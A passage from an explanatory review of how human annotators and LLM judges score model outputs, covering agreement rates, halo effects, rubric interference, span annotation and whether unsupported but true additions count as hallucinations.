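| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowd workers found fewer factual errors as the outputs' tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The rate of errors found by the crowd workers was a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs and less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Anyone relying on the crowd labels would have concluded that telling a model to sound confident makes it more accurate.

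The researchers' own figures are rough. Their percentages fit about 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the increase could be due to chance. It could also be due to length, since the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. They also admit that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by a small sample.

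Part of the problem may be lack of time. Crowd workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time, they were supposed to read the prompt and both responses, answer every question about each response, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Many presumably didn't look anything up and judged by how the text sounded. Giving these annotators more time might help more than improving the definitions.

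The missed errors also make the regression harder to interpret. If crowd annotators missed most of the factual errors when labelling factuality, it would get a low weight even if it mattered a great deal to the people giving overall scores. The regression doesn't show whether those people overlooked factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind. Either way, a high overall score is poor evidence that a response is accurate.

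Asking annotators about separate errors also changes their overall scores. When the workers who checked for errors rated overall quality, their ratings were more closely tied to the errors than the ratings from workers who only rated quality. An evaluator who wants an overall score as an independent check on the error scores should therefore get it from different people.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about annotators are likely to stay relevant longer, because crowd workers still have limited time and can't check a fact just by reading the sentence that states it. Current models write fluently whether or not they are right, which probably makes the task harder. In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) adapted some of the error types for Russian and measured agreement, but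 they didn't repeat the swapped-prompt or tone experiments.

### Agreement by error type and by unit

For REPA, three in-house annotators compared pairs of responses to 1,003 queries. For each error type, they said whether one response was better, both were good or both were bad. The table shows how often at least two of them agreed.

| Question | Majority reached |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | 89.0% |
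| Factuality | 89.3% |
| Relevance | 90.4% |
| Code-switching (slipping into another language) | 95.6% |
| Fluency | 96.2% |
| Repetition | 96.5% |
| Sudden interruption | 98.9% |
| Harmfulness, contradiction, refusal | 100% |

These percentages are much less impressive than they look. With four possible answers, at least two of three annotators would agree 62.5% of the time if they all chose at random. If each of them answered "both good" 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random among the other three, they would reach a majority about 98% of the time. So the perfect figures for harmfulness and refusal may mean only that those errors were rare. (Pugachev and colleagues also describe agreement as 95% or higher throughout, which doesn't match their own figures.)

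REPA provides some evidence that annotators can separate criteria. Llama 2 chat models came first on overall preference under all three ranking methods. But the top model for fluency was always either Mistral-7B-Saiga or ruGPT-3.5-13B, so the annotators were not simply repeating their overall preference for every question.

Factuality had the lowest agreement of any error type in Hosking and colleagues' study and of those listed in the REPA table, while GEM's raters agreed more about facts than about grammar. This is probably because GEM's raters only had to compare a short text with two to seven facts on the same page, whereas annotators in the other two studies had to know or look up whether a statement was true. Agreement seems to depend more on how much work a criterion takes to check than on whether it concerns content or form.

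Agreement also depends on whether it is measured on whole responses or on the exact words marked as wrong. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied documents or data. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported or contradictory spans in each response. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of spans. Neither figure is corrected for chance. Since 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination, chance agreement on whole responses would be about 51%, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.83. That is good agreement, and the annotators were relatively well qualified. They had degrees in English, communications or a related field and were paid $25 an hour.

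Two annotators can also agree on a label that is wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined test data from six human-annotated collections, including RAGTruth, and ran a GPT-5-mini detector on the data. The detector's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. It missed the other 2,524 completely, and GPT-5.4 classified 64% of those as labelling errors by the human annotators. If GPT-5.4 was right, about one in six of all the human-marked spans is wrong. However, nobody checked its classifications, and the two models come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes. The estimate also leaves out any errors that the annotators failed to mark.

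Annotation guidelines also create differences between datasets. Annotators marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries as hallucinated, but 46.6% in a set of summaries from 2020. The older summaries came from much weaker models, which must explain much of the difference, but Huang and Lane note that some guidelines call for marking the shortest possible span and others a broader one.

Many evaluations don't provide enough information for readers to judge the labels. Of the 64 that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 reported no agreement figure, and only two reported low agreement. The researchers suspect that some authors leave out low figures because they fear their papers will be rejected, so published figures may overstate how well annotators usually agree.

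### Separate tasks, hidden sources and trained annotators

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested the remedies most directly, in *RankME*. Crowd workers rated 300 short texts, each written from a set of source facts, on three criteria. *Informativeness* was whether the text gave all the useful information in the source facts, *naturalness* was whether a native speaker could have written it, and *quality* was an overall rating. In one setup, workers gave all three ratings together with the source facts in view. In the other, each rating was a separate task, and workers who rated naturalness didn't see the source facts.

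The table shows the correlations for an ordinary six-point scale and for RankME, in which workers rate several texts side by side relative to a reference text.

| Criteria | Six-point scale: together | Six-point scale: separately | RankME: together | RankME: separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
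| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that annotators can keep the criteria apart when they score each one in a separate task. The correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the setup also hid the source from annotators, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

The loss of correlation between quality and naturalness is also partly a problem. The two should correlate at least somewhat, because the definition of quality explicitly included grammar and fluency. When the tasks were separate, workers who rated quality seem to have paid attention mainly to whether the facts were right, perhaps because they had the source in front of them. Naturalness and informativeness, the two criteria an evaluator would most want to separate, were barely correlated even when workers rated them together, so this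 study had little halo effect between form and content to remove.

Separate tasks did make the ratings more consistent. When workers rated texts using the RankME method, a measure of their agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality. This is a good reason to use separate tasks even where a rating on one criterion does not influence the other. The texts came from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition whose organisers also collected naturalness and quality ratings separately. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) justifies this as a way to minimise the correlation between the two. But a low correlation is a poor goal in itself, since weak systems often make errors of both kinds.

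Workers could also distinguish two kinds of content error. Novikova and colleagues gave them one checkbox for added information and another for missing information. The system Slug2Slug ranked first on added information, while TGen ranked first on missing information. A checkbox about a specific error may be harder to answer from a general impression.

The evidence for training annotators is less direct. Hosking and colleagues found far more factual errors than their crowd workers did, but they probably also spent more time on each output and knew what the experiment was about. Crowd workers and experts both scored the SummEval summaries, which allows another comparison. Only three of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed mentioned training, so it is either rare or rarely reported.

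Hiding the source from raters who score grammar is easy and makes sense, because they can't mark a sentence down for getting the facts wrong if they can't see the facts. Raters who score accuracy, however, have to read the text, so clumsy sentences may still affect their scores. Someone else could list the facts that the text states, and the accuracy raters could then compare only that list with the source. GEM's rule-based system would be a good candidate for this, since raters who never saw its awkward English couldn't mark down its accuracy because of it. The list would need checking too, because the person making it could miss or misread a fact.

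## Whether LLM judges can keep the criteria apart

LLM judges can easily score each criterion separately, since a new call doesn't include the earlier scores. But bad grammar could still lower an accuracy score, as with human annotators.

### Texts damaged in one way

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether LLM judges keep criteria apart by damaging one property of a text and checking which scores changed. They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria were more closely correlated than experts' scores for the same summaries. They drew on about 300 papers to define 11 criteria, then designed 18 kinds of damage, each meant to affect one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. GPT-4 applied the damage to 1,000 texts, and GPT-3.5 scored the original and damaged versions on one criterion at a time.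 Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect.

The table shows the average number of points GPT-3.5 deducted for five kinds of damage. The second column gives the closest fault from the Lind replies.

| Damage | Lind fault | Grammaticality | Non-hallucination | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb forms | "Lind are" | 2.97 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
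| Added details | "Award-winning" | 0.41 | 2.17 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Deleted sentence | No birthplace | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Swapped names or things | "Lawyer" | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| Conflicting facts | None | 2.78 | 3.41 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

Some of these drops are correct. Wrong verb forms should lower the grammar score, and added details should lower the hallucination score. But swaps like "tablet" to "smartphone", which leave a sentence grammatical, lowered the grammar score by 2.11 points, about 70% as much as wrong verb forms did. Deleting a whole sentence barely lowered the scores, even for informativeness. A developer who trusted these scores would mistake wrong facts for bad grammar and miss the omissions.

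When Hu and colleagues told the model to rely only on the given criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. Leaving the criterion blank produced much the same pattern, which suggests that the model tended to penalise bad grammar and contradictions whatever the criterion. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage, but its scores on the other criteria changed more when they should have stayed the same. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, hardly distinguished between the criteria.

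These judges had the problem even though each prompt asked about a single criterion, so separate calls didn't solve it. All three models are now very old, and later research has mostly covered other questions, so it is unclear how far current judges have the same problem.

### The same item alone and in a list

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, is about judges that score a whole rubric in one call. The researchers found that a judge's verdict on one item also depends on the other items in the rubric, when it should depend only on the output and that item. They call this *rubric interference*.

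They tested this by changing the list in four ways while keeping the output the same. *Expansion* compares the verdict on an item judged alone with the verdict on the same item in the full list. *Subsetting* compares a short list with a longer one that contains it. *Reordering* shuffles the items. *Noise injection* adds items written for unrelated conversations, which the judge should ignore.

The table shows how the open model Qwen3-32B did on two of the three datasets. HealthBench's items are yes/no questions, while ResearchQA's items rate science answers on a five-level scale. The researchers used at most ten items per output.

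| Change to the list | HealthBench: verdicts that matched | HealthBench: outputs with every verdict matching | ResearchQA: verdicts that matched | ResearchQA: outputs with every verdict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or in the full list | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Reordered | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Unrelated items added | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

The 36% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because only about 11% of the HealthBench verdicts changed and a single change stops an output from matching completely. If each verdict had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, an output with ten items would match completely about 30% of the time. Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain the changes, though. Repeated runs on the same list agreed at 0.98 or more, and if that figure is per verdict, random variation alone would have left about 82%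 of ten-item outputs matching completely.

The effect of longer lists varied by benchmark. When the list grew from two items to eight, the share of Qwen3-32B's verdicts that matched fell from 89.5% to 88.4% on HealthBench and from 83.7% to 76.0% on ResearchQA.

Interference also differs from a halo effect, which pulls an output's scores towards each other, because this study counts any change, whatever its direction. In one example, a judge gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it scored them together. Shuffling a list changed about as many verdicts as expanding it, so much of the problem may come from an item's position rather than the content of its neighbours.

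### Training a judge to ignore the other items

The researchers' remedy is Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which uses a model's own judgements of single items to train it on full lists. The judge writes a report on the full list, with an analysis and a verdict for each item, and a program splits the report into its analyses. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each analysis with only the relevant item in its prompt and assigns a probability to every word. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's.

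A second part of the training preserves the verdicts and layout. Without it, the model stopped producing usable reports within tens of training steps. The researchers also shuffled the lists and sometimes added unrelated items. The method uses the single-item judgements instead of human labels.

The table shows the share of outputs for which every verdict matched, before and after training. FLASK, the third dataset, uses the same three criteria for every output.

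| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains on ResearchQA are large. The gain on HealthBench, from 34% to 38%, is less convincing, partly because the researchers kept only a tenth of each dataset for testing. That leaves about 50 medical conversations, so the gain amounts to two conversations.

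Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Training Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA alone raised its share of matching verdicts on FLASK from 72.2% to 82.0%, a slightly larger gain than training on FLASK itself produced. Trained judges also wrote longer reports, which reduces the saving from using a single call. Qwen3-8B's average HealthBench report grew from 405 to 611 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

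### Halo effects in essay scores

The evidence on halo effects themselves is more favourable to LLM judges. In Sunkavalli's first comparison, the correlation left between criteria after the adjustments described earlier averaged 0.264 for LLM judges scoring Brazilian exam essays and 0.148 for human raters scoring English-language essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered this comparison before collecting the data.

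Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

| Essay set | LLM judges: median and range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. But the measure depends heavily on whose scores the statistical model includes. The same human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges. The second comparison wasn't pre-registered either, and Sunkavalli ran it only after a reviewer objected to the first. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right.

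Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more critical of LLM judges in *Curse of Knowledge*. They use the term *criteria entanglement* for a halo effect in judges that score several criteria at once. To measure it, they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite outputs to exploit the effect without changing the outputs' meaning, then counted how often a judge's score rose by a set amount.

For creative writing, the rewritten versions succeeded 19–38% of the time, depending on the judge, against 4–19% for a baseline without the rewriting. For role-play, the rates were 9–28% against 4–15%, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rewritten versions succeeded less often than the baseline. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the role-play rubric, which deducts points for each criterion independently.

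This is fairly indirect evidence of a halo effect. A higher total could mean that a strength on one criterion raised the scores on the others, but the rewriting could also have improved the text. Hu and colleagues' method suits the question better because it tracks each score separately.

### Experts, crowd workers and judges on SummEval

SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 older systems, can be used to compare LLM judges directly with people. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. *Coherence* means that the summary is well organised, and *relevance* means that it includes the important content and leaves out the rest. *Consistency* means that the article supports every statement, and *fluency* means that each sentence is well formed.

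Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries with a separate prompt for each criterion. The fluency prompt left out the source article. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each set of scores and the experts' median. The last column shows the average alpha between each expert and the median of the other two.

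| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

On every criterion except fluency, the LLM judges were much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were. On relevance, the judges did at least as well as a typical expert.

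The experts also separated the criteria better than the crowd did. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between each pair of criteria, treating the two sets of scores as if they came from two raters. For the crowd workers, every pair had an alpha between 0.36 and 0.57, so they came close to giving the same score on all four criteria. For the experts, coherence was related to relevance (0.52) and consistency to fluency (0.43), while the other four pairs had slightly negative alphas. The experts' training in summarisation research may explain the difference, but they also had a second round to correct their scores, which raised agreement among them from 0.41 to 0.71.

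Alpha averaged over all six pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. By this measure, the LLM judges separate the criteria about as well as the experts, but not in the same way. Gemma 3's most closely related pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), which the experts kept apart, and its alpha for consistency and fluency was −0.42.

The average may also make the judges look better at keeping the criteria apart than they are. Alpha compares the actual scores, so it falls when a judge is lenient on one criterion and harsh on another. Both judges scored consistency high and fluency much lower, which would lower alpha even if the same summaries scored best on both.

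### What the judges' activations contain

Haldar and colleagues also examined the models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly. They found 42 to 87 such features for each criterion in Gemma 3, and 44 to 75 in Qwen 3.5.

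Different criteria had different features. When the researchers selected features for the same criterion on two halves of the data, the overlap averaged 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5. For two different criteria, it averaged 0.62 for Gemma 3 and 0.40 for Qwen 3.5. So the activations contain separate information about each criterion. This doesn't quite prove that the judges apply the criteria separately, because the researchers chose the features using the experts' scores, which also differ between criteria.

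They then trained a simple statistical model, called a *probe*, to predict the experts' scores from these features. On 320 summaries kept for testing, the probes agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. The difference was largest for fluency, where the judges' reported scores had an alpha of −0.42 (Gemma 3) and −0.11 (Qwen 3.5), while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60.

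The probes had an advantage because they were trained on 1,280 summaries with expert scores, while the judges were given none. When the researchers fitted the judges' reported scores in the same way, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The judges apparently had more information about fluency than their scores conveyed.

### Fluency scores and lower-case summaries

The wording of the fluency rubric may explain much of the disagreement. Under SummEval's definition, sentences should have "no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences". Haldar and colleagues added descriptions of the five score levels, and a summary could get a 5 only if it had no formatting problems "of any kind". But the summaries in SummEval are entirely in lower case, and the paper's example also has stray spaces before punctuation, so a judge that followed the rubric literally could hardly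 give any of them a 5.

The experts gave 86% of the summaries a median fluency score of 5, so they evidently ignored the missing capitals. Gemma 3 matched the experts' score only 13% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 only 25%. Most of the models' other scores were lower than the experts'.

Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the scores, was positive for both judges (0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5), so they weren't ranking the summaries backwards despite the negative alphas. Both values were lower than for coherence (0.43 and 0.42). The judges' main fault was therefore that they were too strict, though they were also somewhat weak at telling better sentences from worse ones.

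Haldar and colleagues mention the rubric as a possible cause but didn't vary it. A simple test would be to restore the capitals and score the summaries again. If alpha rose sharply, that would mean the judges had been following the written definition more closely than the experts did. In GEM, LLM judges gave nearly every text top marks for grammar, so they don't seem to be harsh about form in general.

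### Asking the judge to mark errors

A judge can also mark the words that are wrong, as human annotators do in many of the schemes described earlier. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gave LLMs the source, the text, the list of error types and the guidelines written for human annotators. For each error, the model had to return a short reason, the exact words and the number of the error type. This makes its judgement easier to check than a score, because a reader can see which words it marked and the reason it gave.

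They tried it on three tasks. The first was checking weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports against data, with error types such as "contradictory" and "not checkable". The second was marking major and minor errors in translations, and the third was finding 18 propaganda techniques in news articles.

Their measure of agreement gives partial credit for overlapping spans. Suppose one annotator marks "award-winning" (13 characters) and another marks "an award-winning architect" (26 characters). The longer span covers all of the shorter one, and the shorter covers half of the longer, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Under the strict version, the score drops to 0 if the annotators choose different error types, so this version also measures whether they distinguish the types in the same way.

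Kasner and colleagues report that the LLMs agreed moderately with skilled human annotators, in some settings about as much as the humans agreed with each other. When they inspected a sample by hand, 49.5% of the LLMs' annotations were completely correct, rising to 56.5% for models that reason before answering. Crowd workers, the best 50 of 230 people who took a qualifying test, did about as well. An LLM can therefore replace such workers more cheaply, but about half of its annotations will still be at least partly wrong. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be better.

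The prompt affected the results considerably. On a small development set, removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.16 to 0.09 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.23 to 0.19. When Llama 3.3 was asked to reason step by step, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, because it often found reasons to excuse real errors.

### One call for each criterion or one for all

Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more than judging the whole rubric in one call, but less than the number of calls would suggest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive LLM judges both ways on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although changes in how a third-party service routed the DeepSeek requests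 may have affected that figure. A likely reason for the modest increase is that much of the cost comes from the judge's reasoning, and it has to reason about every criterion either way.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score essay traits this way, the median halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Separate calls also prevent rubric interference, since the prompt contains no other items.

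Checking criteria separately also changes which errors a judge finds. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Judges that checked every criterion at once never found more than about 15, however many there were. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. That is probably a good trade for a developer who wants to find as many errors as possible, but it may not be for one who wants to know whether an output is free of errors.

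It is much less clear whether separate calls make the scores more *accurate*. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text, on nine sets of outputs, which gave 27 comparisons. The LLM judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in four comparisons when judging one criterion at a time, and in three when judging whole rubrics. They were significantly less accurate in four comparisons with either method. This compares the two methods only indirectly, but any large benefit from separate calls should have been visible.

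The rubric interference study also contains some evidence in favor of judging the full list at once. On HealthBench, before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged the full list and 72.9% when it judged items alone. The larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged items alone. The researchers acknowledge that related items may sometimes provide useful context, and that judging items alone isn't always right.

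Training for consistency didn't reliably help either. After SARA, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on single items matched its full-list verdicts more often (87.4%, up from 81.9%), but its full-list agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. The paper says that agreement was "preserved or improved", which is true of the full-list results for the other three models but not for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so agreement with it is only a rough guide to accuracy.

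A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Sunkavalli's essay judges gave stable scores after one or two calls, but on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. Averaging more calls reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh.

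Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on essays by English learners, the LLM judges and Jev had an average weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.38 with each other but only 0.18 with the human labels. The human raters reached 0.50 among themselves, so unreliable labels can't fully explain the gap. All of these judges rarely gave high scores, putting at most 4.2% of their ratings in the top levels, compared with 36.3% for the human raters.

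Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured this problem for one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited texts in ways that should leave the verdict alone, such as changing the style, and in ways that should change it, such as turning a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the seven judges set to a similar level of consistency, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A judge that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent but would detect none of the edits that mattered.

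An evaluator can run a small version of both tests before relying on a judge's separate scores. Rewording a correct sentence about Mara Lind should leave every score unchanged. Adding "award-winning" should lower the score for added content, and also the adherence score if the prompt has a "using only" constraint, but it should not change the grammar score.

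## When added content counts as an error

Suppose a real Mara Lind has won several awards. Calling Lind "award-winning" is then true, and someone who asked who Lind is might want to know it, but the source doesn't support it. Some evaluators count every unsupported statement as an error, some count only the false ones, and others count only the ones a reader wouldn't want.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give exact definitions of the first two positions:

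$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

Here $R$ is the reference text, $R \models c$ means that $R$ gives enough evidence for the claim $c$, and a value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination. Both tests accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both reject an answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail to a correct answer. Their results differ only for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference doesn't contain.

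### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

The usual terms for these errors, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which covers one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the job both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that he had held the job. Another system dated the mayoral election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the year does not appear in the article.

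Many later papers use "intrinsic" more narrowly, for statements that contradict the source, and "extrinsic" for statements that a reader can't check against it. "Former London mayor" could then count as extrinsic, since the article doesn't confirm or contradict it.

Both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations can be true or false. The year 2016 was an extrinsic hallucination, but it was correct. An intrinsic hallucination can be true if, for example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and the summary says "President Obama".

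The researchers also had annotators check the summaries written by BBC journalists. By the same test, 76.9% of these contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% of the best system's summaries. The journalists had used knowledge that wasn't in the article. An evaluator who counts every unsupported word as an error would therefore fail most of the journalists' summaries.

However, more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were wrong, so it made little practical difference whether an evaluator counted unsupported statements or false ones. The choice matters more for models with more factual knowledge, because more of their additions will be true. The paper argues for accepting true additions that improve a summary, but acknowledges that researchers disagree on this. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also suggests that such additions could improve summaries.

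### Benign and questionable additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tried to record what readers would accept. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans in summaries by ten models. The researchers had chosen passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Annotators could give a suspect span one of three labels:

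- *Benign* means that the span is clearly a hallucination, but common sense, logic or general knowledge supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- *Unwanted* covers every other clear hallucination, either intrinsic (the passage contradicts it) or extrinsic (the passage doesn't support it and it isn't factual).

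The year 2016 is therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definition but probably benign under this one. Some cases don't fit the labels neatly. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage says water has a smell and its summary says water is odourless. The summary looks unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but it meets part of the definition of benign because general knowledge supports it.

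The table shows how the share of summaries with a hallucination depends on which labels count. Each model's rank among the ten is in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% (6) | 70.5% (6) | 80.3% (6) |

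Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better than the much smaller Llama model if only unwanted additions count as errors, and slightly worse if benign ones count too. The percentages are consistent with about 60 summaries per model, so the gap between the two models in the last column is only two summaries. Counting benign additions raises Claude's own rate by much more than that gap, because 21.3% of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. The passages were unusually hard, so none of these rates is typical of ordinary use.

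Annotators found it harder to agree on the intermediate labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either fully consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable was added as a third category. Annotators had discussed their disagreements before these scores were calculated, and agreement before the discussion was sometimes as low as 0. Whether a reader would want an addition may be the question closest to what users care about, but specialists can't answer it very consistently.

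An LLM judge can still reproduce many of these annotators' decisions. The detectors in the original study had balanced accuracies near 50%, no better than guessing. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini with a newer prompting method.

### What the task allows

Much of the disagreement over whether added content is an error disappears once the task is specified. Xu and colleagues sorted tasks into four groups by how the output uses the input. They apply their "baseless information" category only where the task rules out additions.

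The table applies the groups to one invented sentence, "Mara Lind's first building was a library", which appears in none of the prompts.

| Group | Typical tasks | Example prompt | Is the sentence an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Stories, long answers | Write a story about an architect called Mara Lind | No |
| Alignment | Paraphrase, data-to-text | Put Lind's occupation and birthplace into words | Yes |
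| Condensation | Summaries, answers from a document | Summarise this interview with Lind | Yes, unless true background is welcome |
| Continuation | Short answers, dialogue, maths | What was Lind's first building? | Only if false |

The same sentence is fine in a story but wrong in a text that should only restate two facts. Xu and colleagues put stories and long factual answers in the same group, but a made-up library is an error in a factual answer, so the groups don't fully determine what counts as an error. Evaluators also need to know whether the prompt allows additions and, if it does, whether they can be invented or must be factual.

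Testing whether the reference supports an answer is particularly unsuitable for short questions, because the reference is usually an answer key that the model wasn't given. If the key to "Who painted Guernica?" is "Pablo Picasso", the date in the reply "Pablo Picasso, in 1937" is unsupported, even though it is correct.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this matters. One annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. A second annotator labelled 300 of the same answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.808. Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers under two sets of instructions, one to check whether the key supported each answer and the other to check whether the answer was correct. The table adds up the published counts for two of the judges, both since replaced by newer models.

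| Judge and instruction | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, check support | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, check correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, check support | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, check correctness | 54 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 followed the support instruction strictly and flagged about three quarters of the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied it more loosely. Changing the instruction helped most judges, but Llama 3 8B then missed 260 hallucinations, up from 108. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers cut the share of correct answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%, which is good evidence that true additions caused many of the false alarms.

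These are false alarms only if the goal is to measure correctness. GPT-5.4 correctly flagged those answers as unsupported by the key. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support may be the proper test for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents.

### When the source contradicts what the model knows

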